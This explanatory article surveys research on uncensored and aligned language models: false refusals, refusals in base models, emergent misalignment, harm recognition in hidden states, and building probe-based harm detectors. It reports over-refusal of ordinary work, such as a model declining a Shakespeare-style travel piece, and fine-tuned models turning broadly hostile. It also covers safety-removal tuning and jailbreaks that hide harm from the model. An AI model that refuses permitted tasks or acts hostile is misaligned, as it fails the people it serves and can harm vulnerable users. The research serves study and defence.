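Kim and Kim attribute many false refusals to the stock apology, but it cannot be the only cause. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) reports that models made safer without refusal examples still produced more false refusals as their safety improved.

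The kinds of model respond differently to the question "How do I kill a Python process?", which resembles Lambert's Linux example. The replies below are made up for illustration.

A base model may treat a question about how to kill a process as the title of a forum post and continue with "My script has frozen and Ctrl+C does nothing. I'm on Ubuntu," which extends the question instead of answering it. An uncensored model would reply, "Find the process in your system's task manager and end it there. If it doesn't respond, force it to quit." An over-cautious aligned model might say, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with killing."

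Real refusals can be just as strange. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples from SafeLM, a model whose developers built safety into its pretraining. The model refused to describe a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, calling the style inappropriate. It also refused to design a diaper advertisement because it would not help with anything about children's products.

A well-balanced aligned model would answer the Python question much as the uncensored model does. The two would differ when asked how to kill a person. Removing refusals from the training data also does not reliably stop a model from refusing harmless prompts. In the table above, the filtered model refused 8.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, and the model with a large, balanced set of safety examples refused 8.8%.

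### Why some refusals remain

Filtered models still refuse partly because base models refuse before anyone tunes them. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and to a chat model built from each. On average, the base models refused 48% and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless instructions. The researchers counted replies that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot", so they may have missed refusals worded differently.

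Chatbot replies in the pretraining text may partly explain the base models' refusals. Two of the three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were released after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release, yet it also refused about half of the requests. It gave short, blunt refusals or said it did not understand or could not help, whereas Vicuna, a chat model tuned from it, gave long moral explanations.

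A follow-up check in the comments under the post found that Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labelled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant". With the addition of Vicuna's system prompt, which describes an assistant that gives helpful and polite answers, Pythia refused every harmful request, though many of the refusals were again claims of incompetence. One commenter pointed out that assistants commonly decline harmful instructions, and another said that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples for a "henchman". On this account, the base model is predicting how a character with that name would reply. This explains why the system prompt had such a large effect, but nobody in the discussion tested the idea with other characters.

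Refusal rates also vary by model. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested base models on harmful queries from another dataset, BeaverTails. Llama 3 8B refused 48.04% of them, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 35.15% and Mistral 7B refused 15.63%. Kissane and colleagues warn that small differences in the prompt can change a base model's output considerably, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

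For newer models, the pretraining data itself may contain something close to safety data. Commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues noted that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data and that Alibaba included synthetic text and instruction examples in Qwen 2's. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) went further by rewriting seriously harmful web pages as conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. A chat model built on such a base could have been trained on many refusals even if its instruction data contained none. It would fit the definition of an uncensored model, but would be poor evidence of what a model learns from ordinary text.

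Ordinary instruction tuning seems to weaken a base model's tendency to refuse. LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests as a base model, but gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 after Bianchi and colleagues tuned it on Alpaca data. The two tests used different requests, so the size of the change is uncertain. The filtered Llama 2 model in the table kept many more of its refusals, but its makers' keyword search may have missed some refusals in the training data. These experiments cannot separate the refusals that remained from pretraining from those the model learned from examples the filter missed.

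### Tweets from censored and uncensored models

Tuck and Verma (2024), in *Unmasking the Imposters*, tested whether "censored" and "uncensored" models differ in how they write as well as in what they refuse. The four censored models were GPT-4o and the official chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. The five uncensored models were Dolphin versions of the same three open models and Hermes versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. Tuck and Verma first retrained the open models on about 91,000 tweets, then had each model rewrite human tweets, changing the wording but keeping the emotion.

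The human tweets were more toxic than those of most censored models, and many uncensored models came closer to the human level. However, the censored Llama 3 did not consistently suppress toxicity, and its uncensored versions and the Dolphin version of Qwen2 were comparatively mild.

Uncensored models also wrote more like people, but the differences were very small. Tweets averaged 15.65 distinct words when written by people, 15.62 when written by uncensored models and 15.35 when written by censored models. With more than 17,000 tweets from each group of models, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

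Tweets from the Dolphin and Hermes versions were harder to detect than tweets from the official chat models. Tuck and Verma trained classifiers to separate machine-written tweets from human ones, using equal numbers of each. With five copies of a classifier voting together, the F1 score was 0.945 for the official Mistral chat model, 0.887 for its Dolphin version and 0.774 for its Hermes version. For Qwen2, it fell from 0.955 to 0.863 with Dolphin. The drop was smaller for Llama 3, from 0.925 to 0.892 with Dolphin and 0.909 with Hermes.

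Tuck and Verma attribute the drop to the removal of moderation, but their comparison cannot establish this. The variants differ in all their instruction data, not only in safety examples. The largest drop came from the Hermes version of Mistral, which they describe as optimised for code. The retraining also exposed every open model to a large amount of Twitter's own style, and about 27,000 of the 96,000 tweets came from collections for detecting hate speech and offensive language. The results suggest that detectors tuned to official chat models may miss text from community versions, but they are weak evidence about how safety data affects style.

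### Compliance and hostility

People who worry about uncensored models often confuse compliance, such as writing an insult on request, with hostility, such as insulting someone who asked for a recipe. The toxicity scores above don't separate the two, because the prompt may have called for a toxic answer.

When Bianchi and colleagues turned hateful instructions into questions, the model without safety data responded differently. It wrote an argument for a prejudiced claim when told to, but when asked whether it thought the claim was true, it usually gave a safe answer, such as disagreeing. The researchers treat this as inconsistency, and it shows that a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to what it will write. It also suggests that the model's willingness to write hateful text did not come from a general preference for hateful views. The test is narrow, since most of the questions differed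 from the instructions only by an opening such as "Do you think that".

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model becomes broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad example. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues tuned aligned models on code with security holes. The models then behaved in toxic ways on general prompts unrelated to code, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material. Betley and colleagues also reported that the models tuned on insecure code behaved differently from models tuned to accept harmful requests.

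*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which is much closer to an uncensored model. Its developers filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of its training data, then used a reward model to train it to answer every query. On questions designed to reveal misalignment, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned. These fell into a few narrow categories, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general hostility.

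The researchers then fine-tuned both the helpful-only model and its safety-trained counterpart on data full of incorrect answers. Both became highly misaligned, to a similar degree, so safety training gave little protection against this kind of damage.

Later work has reproduced the effect of bad examples many times. *Alignment Pretraining* found it in all four models tested with each of three harmful datasets, even in one pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment rates of 16.67% to 35.00% in four other models after tuning on bad examples, while tuning on good examples rarely produced misaligned answers.

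The rates depend heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a rate of 20% on one set of questions but 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance, which the researchers take as a sign that selection had inflated the higher figure. They also had models complete neutral sentences, so that a violent ending could not count as obeying a request for violence. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 tuned on secure code ended a sentence with "end the friendship", while the version tuned on insecure code had the speaker confront someone with a gun.

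A model that has turned hostile may also refuse less. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment* reports that harmful tuning strengthened patterns in its models' internal activity linked to mockery and manipulation and weakened those linked to refusal. However, the helpful-only GPT-4o had lost its refusals without becoming generally hostile.

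## Whether a model that does not refuse still recognises harm

A model can answer a harmful request and still process it differently from a harmless one. It has harm recognition if a probe of its hidden states can distinguish harmful text from harmless text. The term doesn't imply that the model understands harm or objects to it.

Researchers who want to detect harmful content can use a frozen uncensored model as a representation extractor, which only supplies hidden states to a separate classifier, or probe. An uncensored model looks attractive because an aligned model is usually about to refuse when it reads a harmful message. A probe trained on an aligned model may therefore learn to predict refusals and repeat the model's mistakes.

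The argument that an uncensored model will work has three premises:

1. Pretraining teaches a model to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, so the ability does not depend on safety data.
2. Recognising harm and refusing are separate, so a model can do the one without the other.
3. Instruction tuning without safety data leaves the recognition intact.

There is fairly good evidence that base models distinguish harmful text from harmless text in some way, and that a model can still recognise harm when it no longer refuses. There is much less evidence that this recognition survives the training that produces an uncensored model, and one published comparison appears to contradict this.

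### Harm recognition in base models

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models recognise harm before and after alignment. They used five families of open-weight models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon) with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and ran messages through a base version and a chat version of each. The malicious messages came from three collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test refusals, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. The researchers sampled 500 messages at random and held back 30% for testing.

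At every layer, they fitted two simple classifiers to the last token's hidden state. One was a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, but picks the weights that leave the widest gap between the groups. The other was a neural network with a single layer of 100 units. On the embedding, both did little better than guessing. Their accuracy approached 80% after one layer and exceeded 95% after the first few. Results were about the same for the base and chat versions. The base versions had no safety training, so the information the classifiers used came mostly or entirely from pretraining.

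Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, but their test cannot show that the classifiers relied on such concepts. The two groups of messages came from different sources and may differ in topic and style as well as in harm. A classifier that detected only words like "bomb" and "hack" would also have scored well. The poor results on the embedding don't rule this out, because a classifier could detect words earlier in the message only after the first layer had mixed them in. Accuracy was near 80% after a single layer, when the model had done very little processing, which suggests that vocabulary accounts for a good part of the difference.

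A second test by the same team gives another reason for caution. They added a third group, jailbreak prompts produced by three automated methods, and used the classifiers to sort all three groups. After one layer, the small neural network was already at least 97% accurate in all ten chat models. Automated jailbreaks often contain long templates or strings of odd characters, so the network was probably detecting their format. The five model families also overlap, since Vicuna v1.5 is a tuned version of Llama 2.

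Some of this doubt applies to base-model probes generally. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* fitted probes on base models, and they flagged many harmless prompts that sounded harmful, as would be expected if the probes relied partly on alarming words.

Kissane and colleagues found that three base models refused about half of harmful instructions but only 3% of harmless ones. Because the models begin their replies to the two kinds of instruction differently, their hidden states at the top layer must also differ. It is unclear whether this difference reflects harm or a few trigger words.

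In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined 25 of Olmo 3's published versions, from early pretraining to the final 7-billion-parameter chat model. A linear probe separated morally loaded text from neutral text with 100% accuracy in every version.

The study also measured how the model represents moral content. For each of three collections of moral text, it averaged the hidden states of the moral passages and subtracted the average for the neutral ones. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, pointing from neutral text towards moral text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for right angles to −1 for opposite directions. After 1,000 training steps, the moral directions already had a similarity of 0.869 to their eventual form, and by the end of pretraining the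 similarity was 0.999. Instruction tuning then turned them by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757 with the base model's directions, and later training stages did not move them further.

These results fit the idea that most of the learning happens in pretraining, with two qualifications. The probe scored 100% at every stage, so the test was too easy to show when the model learned anything. The averaged directions did less well than the probe, sorting 67% of passages correctly in one collection of short stories and 97% in a collection of fables. They did about as well on paraphrases, so the model had probably not just memorised the original wording.

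Moral content is also not the same as harm. One of the paper's example moral sentences is about a woman who returns the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake, and its neutral partner is about a woman who counts her change. A probe that separates these two sentences detects a moral question, but it would be no use for catching requests for malware. The study identifies a separate harm direction from pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and this direction only partly overlaps with the moral ones. However, the study does not report probe accuracy for harm across the stages of pretraining.

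### Telling recognition apart from refusal

An aligned model may process a harmful request differently from a harmless one both because the request is harmful and because the model is going to refuse it. Any test of whether recognition and refusal are separate has to distinguish these two effects.

Zhou and colleagues asked what alignment changes. They used the logit lens, which takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and applies the calculation that normally turns the top layer's hidden state into token probabilities. The result is roughly the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. In aligned models, from about layer 16 to layer 24, normal messages led to positive words and malicious ones to negative words. In the Llama 2 7B base model, both kinds led to the same formatting words, such as "answer". So the classifiers could separate the messages in base models,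 but the separation did not lead to different kinds of reply. The results reported for seven chat models also fit this account. Models whose mid-layer words were most uniform across malicious messages tended to comply with fewer of them, though seven models are too few for much confidence in the correlation.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested the separation with much better matched messages. They wanted to know whether safety prompts help a model notice harmful queries or only make it more likely to refuse. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions that shared a verb, such as how to capture someone against their will and how to capture precious moments with a camera. They discarded pairs in which GPT-3.5 refused the harmless question, checked the rest by hand, and chose questions of similar length. This left 100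 harmful queries averaging 14.0 tokens and 100 harmless ones averaging 13.8.

The researchers gave these queries to eight chat models with 7 billion parameters and sampled 20 replies to each query. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the replies to harmful queries, and the researchers counted every reply it judged safe as a refusal. The table shows the results without a safety prompt. Its middle column counts a query if any of the 20 replies complied. The last column gives the share of all 2,000 replies that complied, calculated from the reply counts in the paper's appendix.

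| Model | Harmful queries answered at least once | Replies that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0% | 0% |
| Code Llama Instruct | 4% | under 1% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 21% | 3% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 | 27% | 10% |
| Orca 2 | 54% | 17% |
| OpenChat 3.5 (December version) | 58% | 19% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 65% | 52% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% | 48% |

Zheng and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot the last input token's hidden state at the top layer. Harmful and harmless queries fell into largely distinct groups, even in models that often complied. Adding a safety prompt did not noticeably separate the groups further, but it moved both in a direction associated with more refusals. With Meta's own safety prompt, Llama 2 Chat refused 21% of the harmless queries at least once, up from 4%. The researchers concluded that the models already recognised harmful queries and that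 safety prompts only made refusal more likely.

The matched verbs and lengths make this stronger evidence than Zhou and colleagues' comparison, at least against an explanation based on format. The wording still differs, since "against their will" appears only in the harmful queries. Refusal could also explain the separation in the charts. Mistral Instruct v0.1 is among the most compliant models in the table, yet it gave safe replies to harmful queries almost half the time and never refused a harmless one. The two groups could therefore look different even if its hidden states tracked only the chance of a refusal. Zheng and colleagues judged the separation from the charts and gave no accuracy on held-out queries.

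Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, addressed the ambiguity by comparing hidden states at two tokens in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct. The first was the last token of the user's message, and the second was the last of the marker tokens that chat software adds between that message and the model's reply. Both hidden states can draw on the whole message. Zheng and colleagues had used only the last token of the whole input.

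The useful cases were the models' mistakes, because in those harm and refusal disagree. Llama 3, for example, refused the question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is about a trading strategy. For each layer and token position, the researchers averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model had refused, and those of harmless requests that it had accepted. They then gave every other request a score:

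s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

Here h is the request's hidden state, the two μ terms are the averages, and cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means the request lies closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the last token of the user's message, the scores generally followed harm. Harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted were closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused were closer to the harmless group. At the last marker, at the end of the whole input, the scores followed refusal instead. A probe fitted there may therefore learn mostly about how the model will reply, while one fitted a few tokens earlier learns more about the request.

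Those scores show only a correlation. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the model uses the harm information by changing its hidden states. They computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average hidden state of harmless requests from that of harmful ones at the user's last token. They computed a refusal direction in the same way from refused and accepted requests at the last marker. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse them, up to 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The two directions were distinct, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

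Since both directions caused refusals, the researchers needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about killing the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", which also often begins a refusal. Steering towards refusal should keep the answer at "No", while steering towards harm should change it to "Certainly". This generally happened in Qwen2 and the other models. Steering harmful requests away from harm changed the answer to "No", but steering them away from refusal did not.

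This is the best evidence that recognition and refusal are separate, but it has limits that matter for detection. The harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals in Llama 2 and Qwen2 than in Llama 3. When averaged over the layers and used as a detector, the score flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. The accepted requests may include many mild or debatable ones, because the researchers drew on SORRY-Bench to find enough of them, and models often answer requests in some of its categories. Some jailbreaks that rephrased harmful requests persuasively also made them score as harmless, so in those cases the models neither recognised the harm nor refused.

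Reblitz-Richardson repeated the steering test on two other models. In Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, adding the harm direction flipped 33% of the answers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct it first flipped 23%, but it flipped none when Reblitz-Richardson fixed the size of the change and compared it with changes in random directions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen result alone. The harm and refusal directions were also clearly separate in GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, with a similarity of 0.16, but this was a measurement and not a causal test.

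The same study tested what information a refusal depends on. Using 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one acceptable and one not, it copied part of the internal activity from one request into the other and measured how far this moved two signals in Olmo 3, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. Copying one moral direction moved the judgement signal by 5% of the full effect, and copying sixteen moved it by 66%. The refusal signal moved by 27% with three directions and by 22% to 24% with more. Copying only the harm direction moved the refusal signal by 33%. The study concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on a narrow harm signal, while moral judgement depends on much more information. However, the sample was small, and the confidence interval for the overall difference between the two signals includes zero.

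Llama 3.1 8B did not fit this pattern. Its refusal signal moved by 85% and its judgement signal by 79%, so the two seem to draw on much the same moral content. Refusal may therefore be more separate from the rest of a model's computation in some models than in others.

This difference also appeared when the study suppressed the models' refusals. Olmo 3's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but its probe for moral content still scored 100%, and the accuracy of its moral judgements fell only from 75% to 73%. In Llama 3.1, accuracy on moral judgements fell from 75% to 60.4%. Random changes to the same model left accuracy at about 74.7%, so suppressing refusals had also removed something the judgements needed. The Olmo result is some evidence that a probe can survive the loss of refusals, but Olmo had few refusals to lose, and its probe concerned moral content, not harm. Both models had also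 had safety training, so neither shows what a model would recognise without it.

The study also compared where refusal and moral content come from. The direction associated with refusals in the Olmo base model had a similarity of only 0.155 to the chat model's refusal direction, so post-training built most of the chat model's refusal mechanism from scratch. The paper compares this with a similarity of 0.999 for moral content, but that figure compares stages within pretraining. The similarity between the base and chat models' moral directions is a fairer comparison, and at 0.757 it is still much higher than the figure for refusal.

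*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing parameters linked to harmful responses made the model much worse at writing them. Either this ability or refusal could be impaired while the other stayed intact. The paper also reports that the ability to write harmful content is dissociated from the abilities to detect it and to explain why it is harmful. If that holds generally, a model's willingness to write such content reveals little about how well it recognises harm.

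*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for a region of a model's parameters or hidden states that is specific to safety, and concluded that safe and harmful behaviour cannot be cleanly separated in that way. That result concerns how a model behaves after further training. Probing is easier because it requires only a difference between two kinds of input.

### What ordinary instruction tuning does to recognition

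Most of the experiments above used aligned models, so they don't directly show whether an uncensored model still recognises harm. *HSF* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined an uncensored model and reported that it could not distinguish harmful from harmless queries. The paper proposes a "hidden state filter", a small classifier that checks an incoming message's hidden states and blocks harmful messages before the model replies. To explain why such a filter should work, it first compares four models.

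Qian and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, which Zhou and colleagues had also used, and had GPT-3.5 write a harmless version of each. The harmful requests averaged 15.05 tokens and the harmless ones 17.14. They recorded the last token's hidden state at the top layer and plotted the first two principal components. A straight line could divide the harmful requests from the harmless ones in Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B v1.5 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which they call aligned, but the two kinds did not separate in WizardLM-30B-Uncensored. They concluded that aligned models are significantly better at telling the two apart, and they say their filter relies on abilities that models develop during alignment.

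The evidence for this claim is one panel of a chart, and there are several other ways to explain what the panel shows. If the claim were right, the whole case for using uncensored models as probes would fail.

The only uncensored model tested, WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, differs from the other three in more than its safety data. It has about four times as many parameters and belongs to an earlier generation, since Hartford built it on Meta's original LLaMA. Its instruction training also used different examples. Any of these differences could change the shape of the chart. A fair comparison would put the model beside the original WizardLM-30B or its base model.

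The choice of layer also favours aligned models. At the top layer, the last token's hidden state is used to predict the first word of the reply. An aligned model begins its replies to harmful and harmless requests with different words, so their hidden states should lie far apart there. An uncensored model begins both with something like "To" or "Here", so their hidden states may lie close together even if earlier layers contain a clear difference. The base models that Zhou and colleagues examined showed a similar pattern. The logit lens gave the same formatting words for both kinds of message, while the classifiers separated them with over 95% accuracy. If the two kinds of request overlap in a chart of the top layer, the model may therefore recognise harm without refusing, or it may not recognise harm at all.

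A two-dimensional chart can also hide a difference that a probe would detect. Suppose 200 hidden states vary mainly by topic, with standard deviations of 10 and 8 units along two directions. Along a third direction, the harmful messages lie around +2 and the harmless ones around −2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. If topic is unrelated to harm, a chart of the first two principal components will show the groups completely mixed. A linear probe would use the third direction to classify nearly every message correctly, because each group's mean lies four standard deviations from the dividing line.

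Charts of the first two components of a model's hidden states leave out much of the variation. In Zheng and colleagues' eight models, those components accounted for between 23% and 55% of it. Harm showed up in those two components and not in the next four, so it was among the largest differences in those models. There is less reason to expect harm to be among the largest differences in a model that treats harmful and harmless requests alike when it replies. Qian and colleagues did not fit a probe to the uncensored model's full hidden states or test their own filter on it, though the filter had an AUC above 0.99 on Llama 2 and Mistral.

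The labels "aligned" and "unaligned" are doubtful too. Qian and colleagues say that Llama 2 and Mistral had extensive safety training, but Zheng and colleagues, going by the models' published descriptions, list only Llama 2 Chat and Code Llama as having had it. Qian and colleagues also found that Mistral complied with 77% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, and they call it "poorly aligned" themselves. Two of the three models that separated the queries may therefore have had little deliberate safety training, which would make them evidence for the premise.

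The same goes for most of Zheng and colleagues' eight models. According to their makers, six of them did not have large amounts of safety training, but harmful queries still separated from harmless ones in all six. These are the closest thing to a positive test with ordinary instruction tuning, but they are not uncensored. Vicuna, for example, probably inherited refusals from ChatGPT, and every model in the group gave safe replies to at least some harmful queries.

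In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues retrained an aligned model on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests followed by compliant answers. The model began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training set, but the harm scores for those requests at the user's last token hardly changed. The refusal scores also changed little, which suggests that such brief training affects how the model replies more than what it computes about the request. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that a model can lose its safe behaviour without losing its information about harmfulness. But the retrained model was safety-removed, not uncensored, so its recognition of harm may be left over from the safety training. It was also retrained on at most 400 examples, far fewer than the 70,000 or so in WizardLM's data.

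Further training can weaken a model's recognition of harm, at least as measured by a linear probe. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) compared ordinary chat models with versions altered and then tuned to resist certain jailbreaks. Linear probes separated harmful from harmless prompts less accurately in some of the altered models. The researchers intended this, because those jailbreaks exploit a clean linear separation. The result doesn't show that ordinary instruction tuning has the same effect.

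### An experiment that would settle it

Refusal rates cannot show whether a model still recognises harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes this point about harmful requests disguised in codes. A model that stops refusing such requests may have lost the information that they are harmful, or it may still have that information but fail to act on it. These two faults need opposite remedies but produce the same outward behaviour. The researchers tried to distinguish them by transferring a probe, then withdrew the attempt as defective.

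The deciding experiment would tune two copies of one base model, one on general instruction data with the refusals filtered out and the other on the same data plus safety examples. Any difference between the copies would then come from the safety examples. *WildTeaming at Scale* already reports such a pair, made from Llama 2 7B, and the two copies differ greatly in how often they answer harmful requests. Researchers would only need to record the hidden states of both copies and the base model. Repeating the tuning with a few different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

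The messages should be matched pairs like those of Zheng and colleagues, in much larger numbers, with some verbs and whole categories of harm reserved for testing. The reserved categories matter because models do not represent all harm along a single direction. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues found that the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other categories, while the corresponding refusal direction averaged 0.89. A probe trained only on violent requests might therefore miss fraud, whether or not the model is uncensored.

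For each model, the researchers would fit a new probe at every layer, both at the user's last token and at the last marker. Reusing a probe from the base model would not be a fair test, because instruction tuning rotated Olmo 3's moral directions by about 40 degrees. A similar rotation of the harm direction could make the old probe fail even though the model still encoded the information.

The results would mean little without controls for vocabulary. One control is a classifier given only the words a message contains. Another is a probe on a copy of the network with random parameters, which has learned nothing but still mixes the words together. The common permutation test, which checks that a probe fails when the labels are shuffled, shows only that the probe has found some real difference, not that the difference is harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reported a probe that passed a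 permutation test on fourteen encodings, but claimed only two after comparing it with a stricter baseline meant to rule out success on text that a model could not decode.

Interventions would show whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous knowledge that safety training hides, cites work of this kind on how recoverable information relates to what a model computes. This matters less for building a detector, because a difference in the hidden states is useful even if the model never acts on it.

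As a made-up example, suppose that on the reserved categories, probes at the best middle layer reach an AUC of 0.92 on the base model and 0.93 on the copy with safety examples, and the word-only classifier reaches 0.75. An AUC of about 0.92 on the uncensored copy would mean that ordinary instruction tuning had left recognition intact. An AUC of 0.78 would mean that the uncensored copy had lost most of the base model's recognition beyond vocabulary, and that safety examples had helped to preserve it. If the word-only classifier also reached 0.92, the messages would be too easy to classify by vocabulary, and the experiment would not test recognition in any of the three models.

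Repeating Qian and colleagues' chart on the same models would also test their result. If the uncensored copy's messages overlapped on the chart while its probes still scored 0.92, the overlap they saw in WizardLM-30B-Uncensored would most likely be due to the layer and the two components they chose to plot. If the probes failed too, their conclusion would have much better support than the chart gave it.

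## Building a harm detector from an uncensored model's hidden states

To build a harm detector, a researcher trains a probe on the hidden states of a frozen model, and the steps are the same for any open-weight model. Nobody seems to have published a detector built on an uncensored model, so the evidence comes from detectors built on other models and from a few experiments with models that rarely refuse.

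### Collecting the messages

The builder needs a few hundred messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless. If the two groups also differ in some other way, the probe may pick up that difference instead. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives an example from two widely used collections. The harmful requests in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while the harmless instructions in Alpaca usually don't, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation could separate them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting any probe.

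Vocabulary is harder to control for than punctuation. One remedy is matched pairs, which Zheng and colleagues used. XSTest has a similar design, in which each of the eight types of unsafe prompt reuses the alarming words of one or two of the ten types of safe prompt.

The builder then divides the messages into one part for fitting the probe, another for choosing the layer and the threshold, and a third for the final test. It helps to leave some kinds of message out of the fitting data entirely. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos sorted XSTest's prompts into eight groups and tested each probe on a group left out of its fitting data, so a probe could not score well by learning that "kill" is often followed by "a person".

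A detector that checks both users' requests and the chat model's answers needs labelled examples of both. The BeaverTails dataset, for example, has about 364,000 question-answer pairs, each marked safe or unsafe.

### Extracting the hidden states and fitting the probe

Next, the builder runs every message through the frozen model and saves the hidden states at each layer. The builder can include or omit the marker tokens that chat software adds, but must make the same choice when the detector is in use. Tsatsos omitted them so that a base model and the chat model made from it received the same tokens.

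The probe takes a single list of numbers for each message. Tsatsos averaged the states of the last eight tokens instead of keeping only the last token's state. Llorente-Saguer took the maximum across tokens at each position in the list, so if three tokens have the values 0.2, 1.1 and −0.4 at some position, the combined list has 1.1 there.

The choice of how to extract hidden states changes which direction a probe finds. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer computed one harm direction from the maximum over the message's tokens and another from the last token of the full chat format. The two directions lay about 73 degrees apart, yet each still separated harmful from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 when applied to hidden states extracted the other way. A probe therefore finds one of several usable directions, and there may be no single "harm feature".

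Before fitting the linear probe, Tsatsos rescaled each number in the hidden state by subtracting its average over the fitting messages and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a few positions with very large values would dominate the sum. Tsatsos also penalized large weights during fitting, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the 450 messages.

The builder fits one probe at every layer and keeps the layer with the best AUC on messages set aside for choosing it. Several layers usually work about equally well. The layer Tsatsos selected ranged from 12 to 23 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27 to 45 for Qwen2.5 14B, depending on which prompts were in the fitting set.

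The middle layers of an uncensored model seem the best place to start, since its top layer mostly encodes the first word of a compliant reply. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe on the last input token reached an AUC of 0.946 at layer 16. The researchers then altered the computation at single later layers. In a few cases this changed a refusal into a harmful answer even though the layer 16 probe had strongly flagged the prompt as harmful, so the information was available before the later layers determined the reply.

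### A worked example

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a builder has fitted a probe with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, and has set the threshold at 0.6 using an earlier batch of labelled messages. Six new messages arrive, with these invented hidden states:

| Message | Harmful? | Hidden state h | w·h + b | Score | Flagged? |
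|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get into my ex-wife's email? | Yes | (1.5, 0.2, 1.0) | 2.3 | 0.91 | Yes |
| How do I poison my neighbour's dog? | Yes | (1.2, 0.4, 0.6) | 1.3 | 0.79 | Yes |
| How do I shoot a child's portrait in low light? | No | (1.0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.69 | Yes |
| How can I make my tenant's flat too cold to live in? | Yes | (0.8, 0.5, 1.2) | 0.7 | 0.67 | Yes |
| How do I renew my passport? | No | (0.1, 0.8, 0.6) | −1.3 | 0.21 | No |
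| How do I bake sourdough bread? | No | (0.2, 1.0, 0.4) | −1.4 | 0.20 | No |

For the message about the dog, the weighted sum is 2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.3. Adding b gives 1.3, and sigmoid(1.3) is about 0.79, which is above the threshold.

The detector catches all three harmful messages but wrongly flags one of the three harmless ones, the question about photography. Its recall is therefore 100%, its precision is 75%, and its false-positive rate is one in three. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would clear the photography question but miss the landlord's message about the cold flat. No threshold classifies all six messages correctly, because the photography question scores higher than the landlord's message. The AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89, because the harmful message scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless message.

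### Thresholds and false alarms

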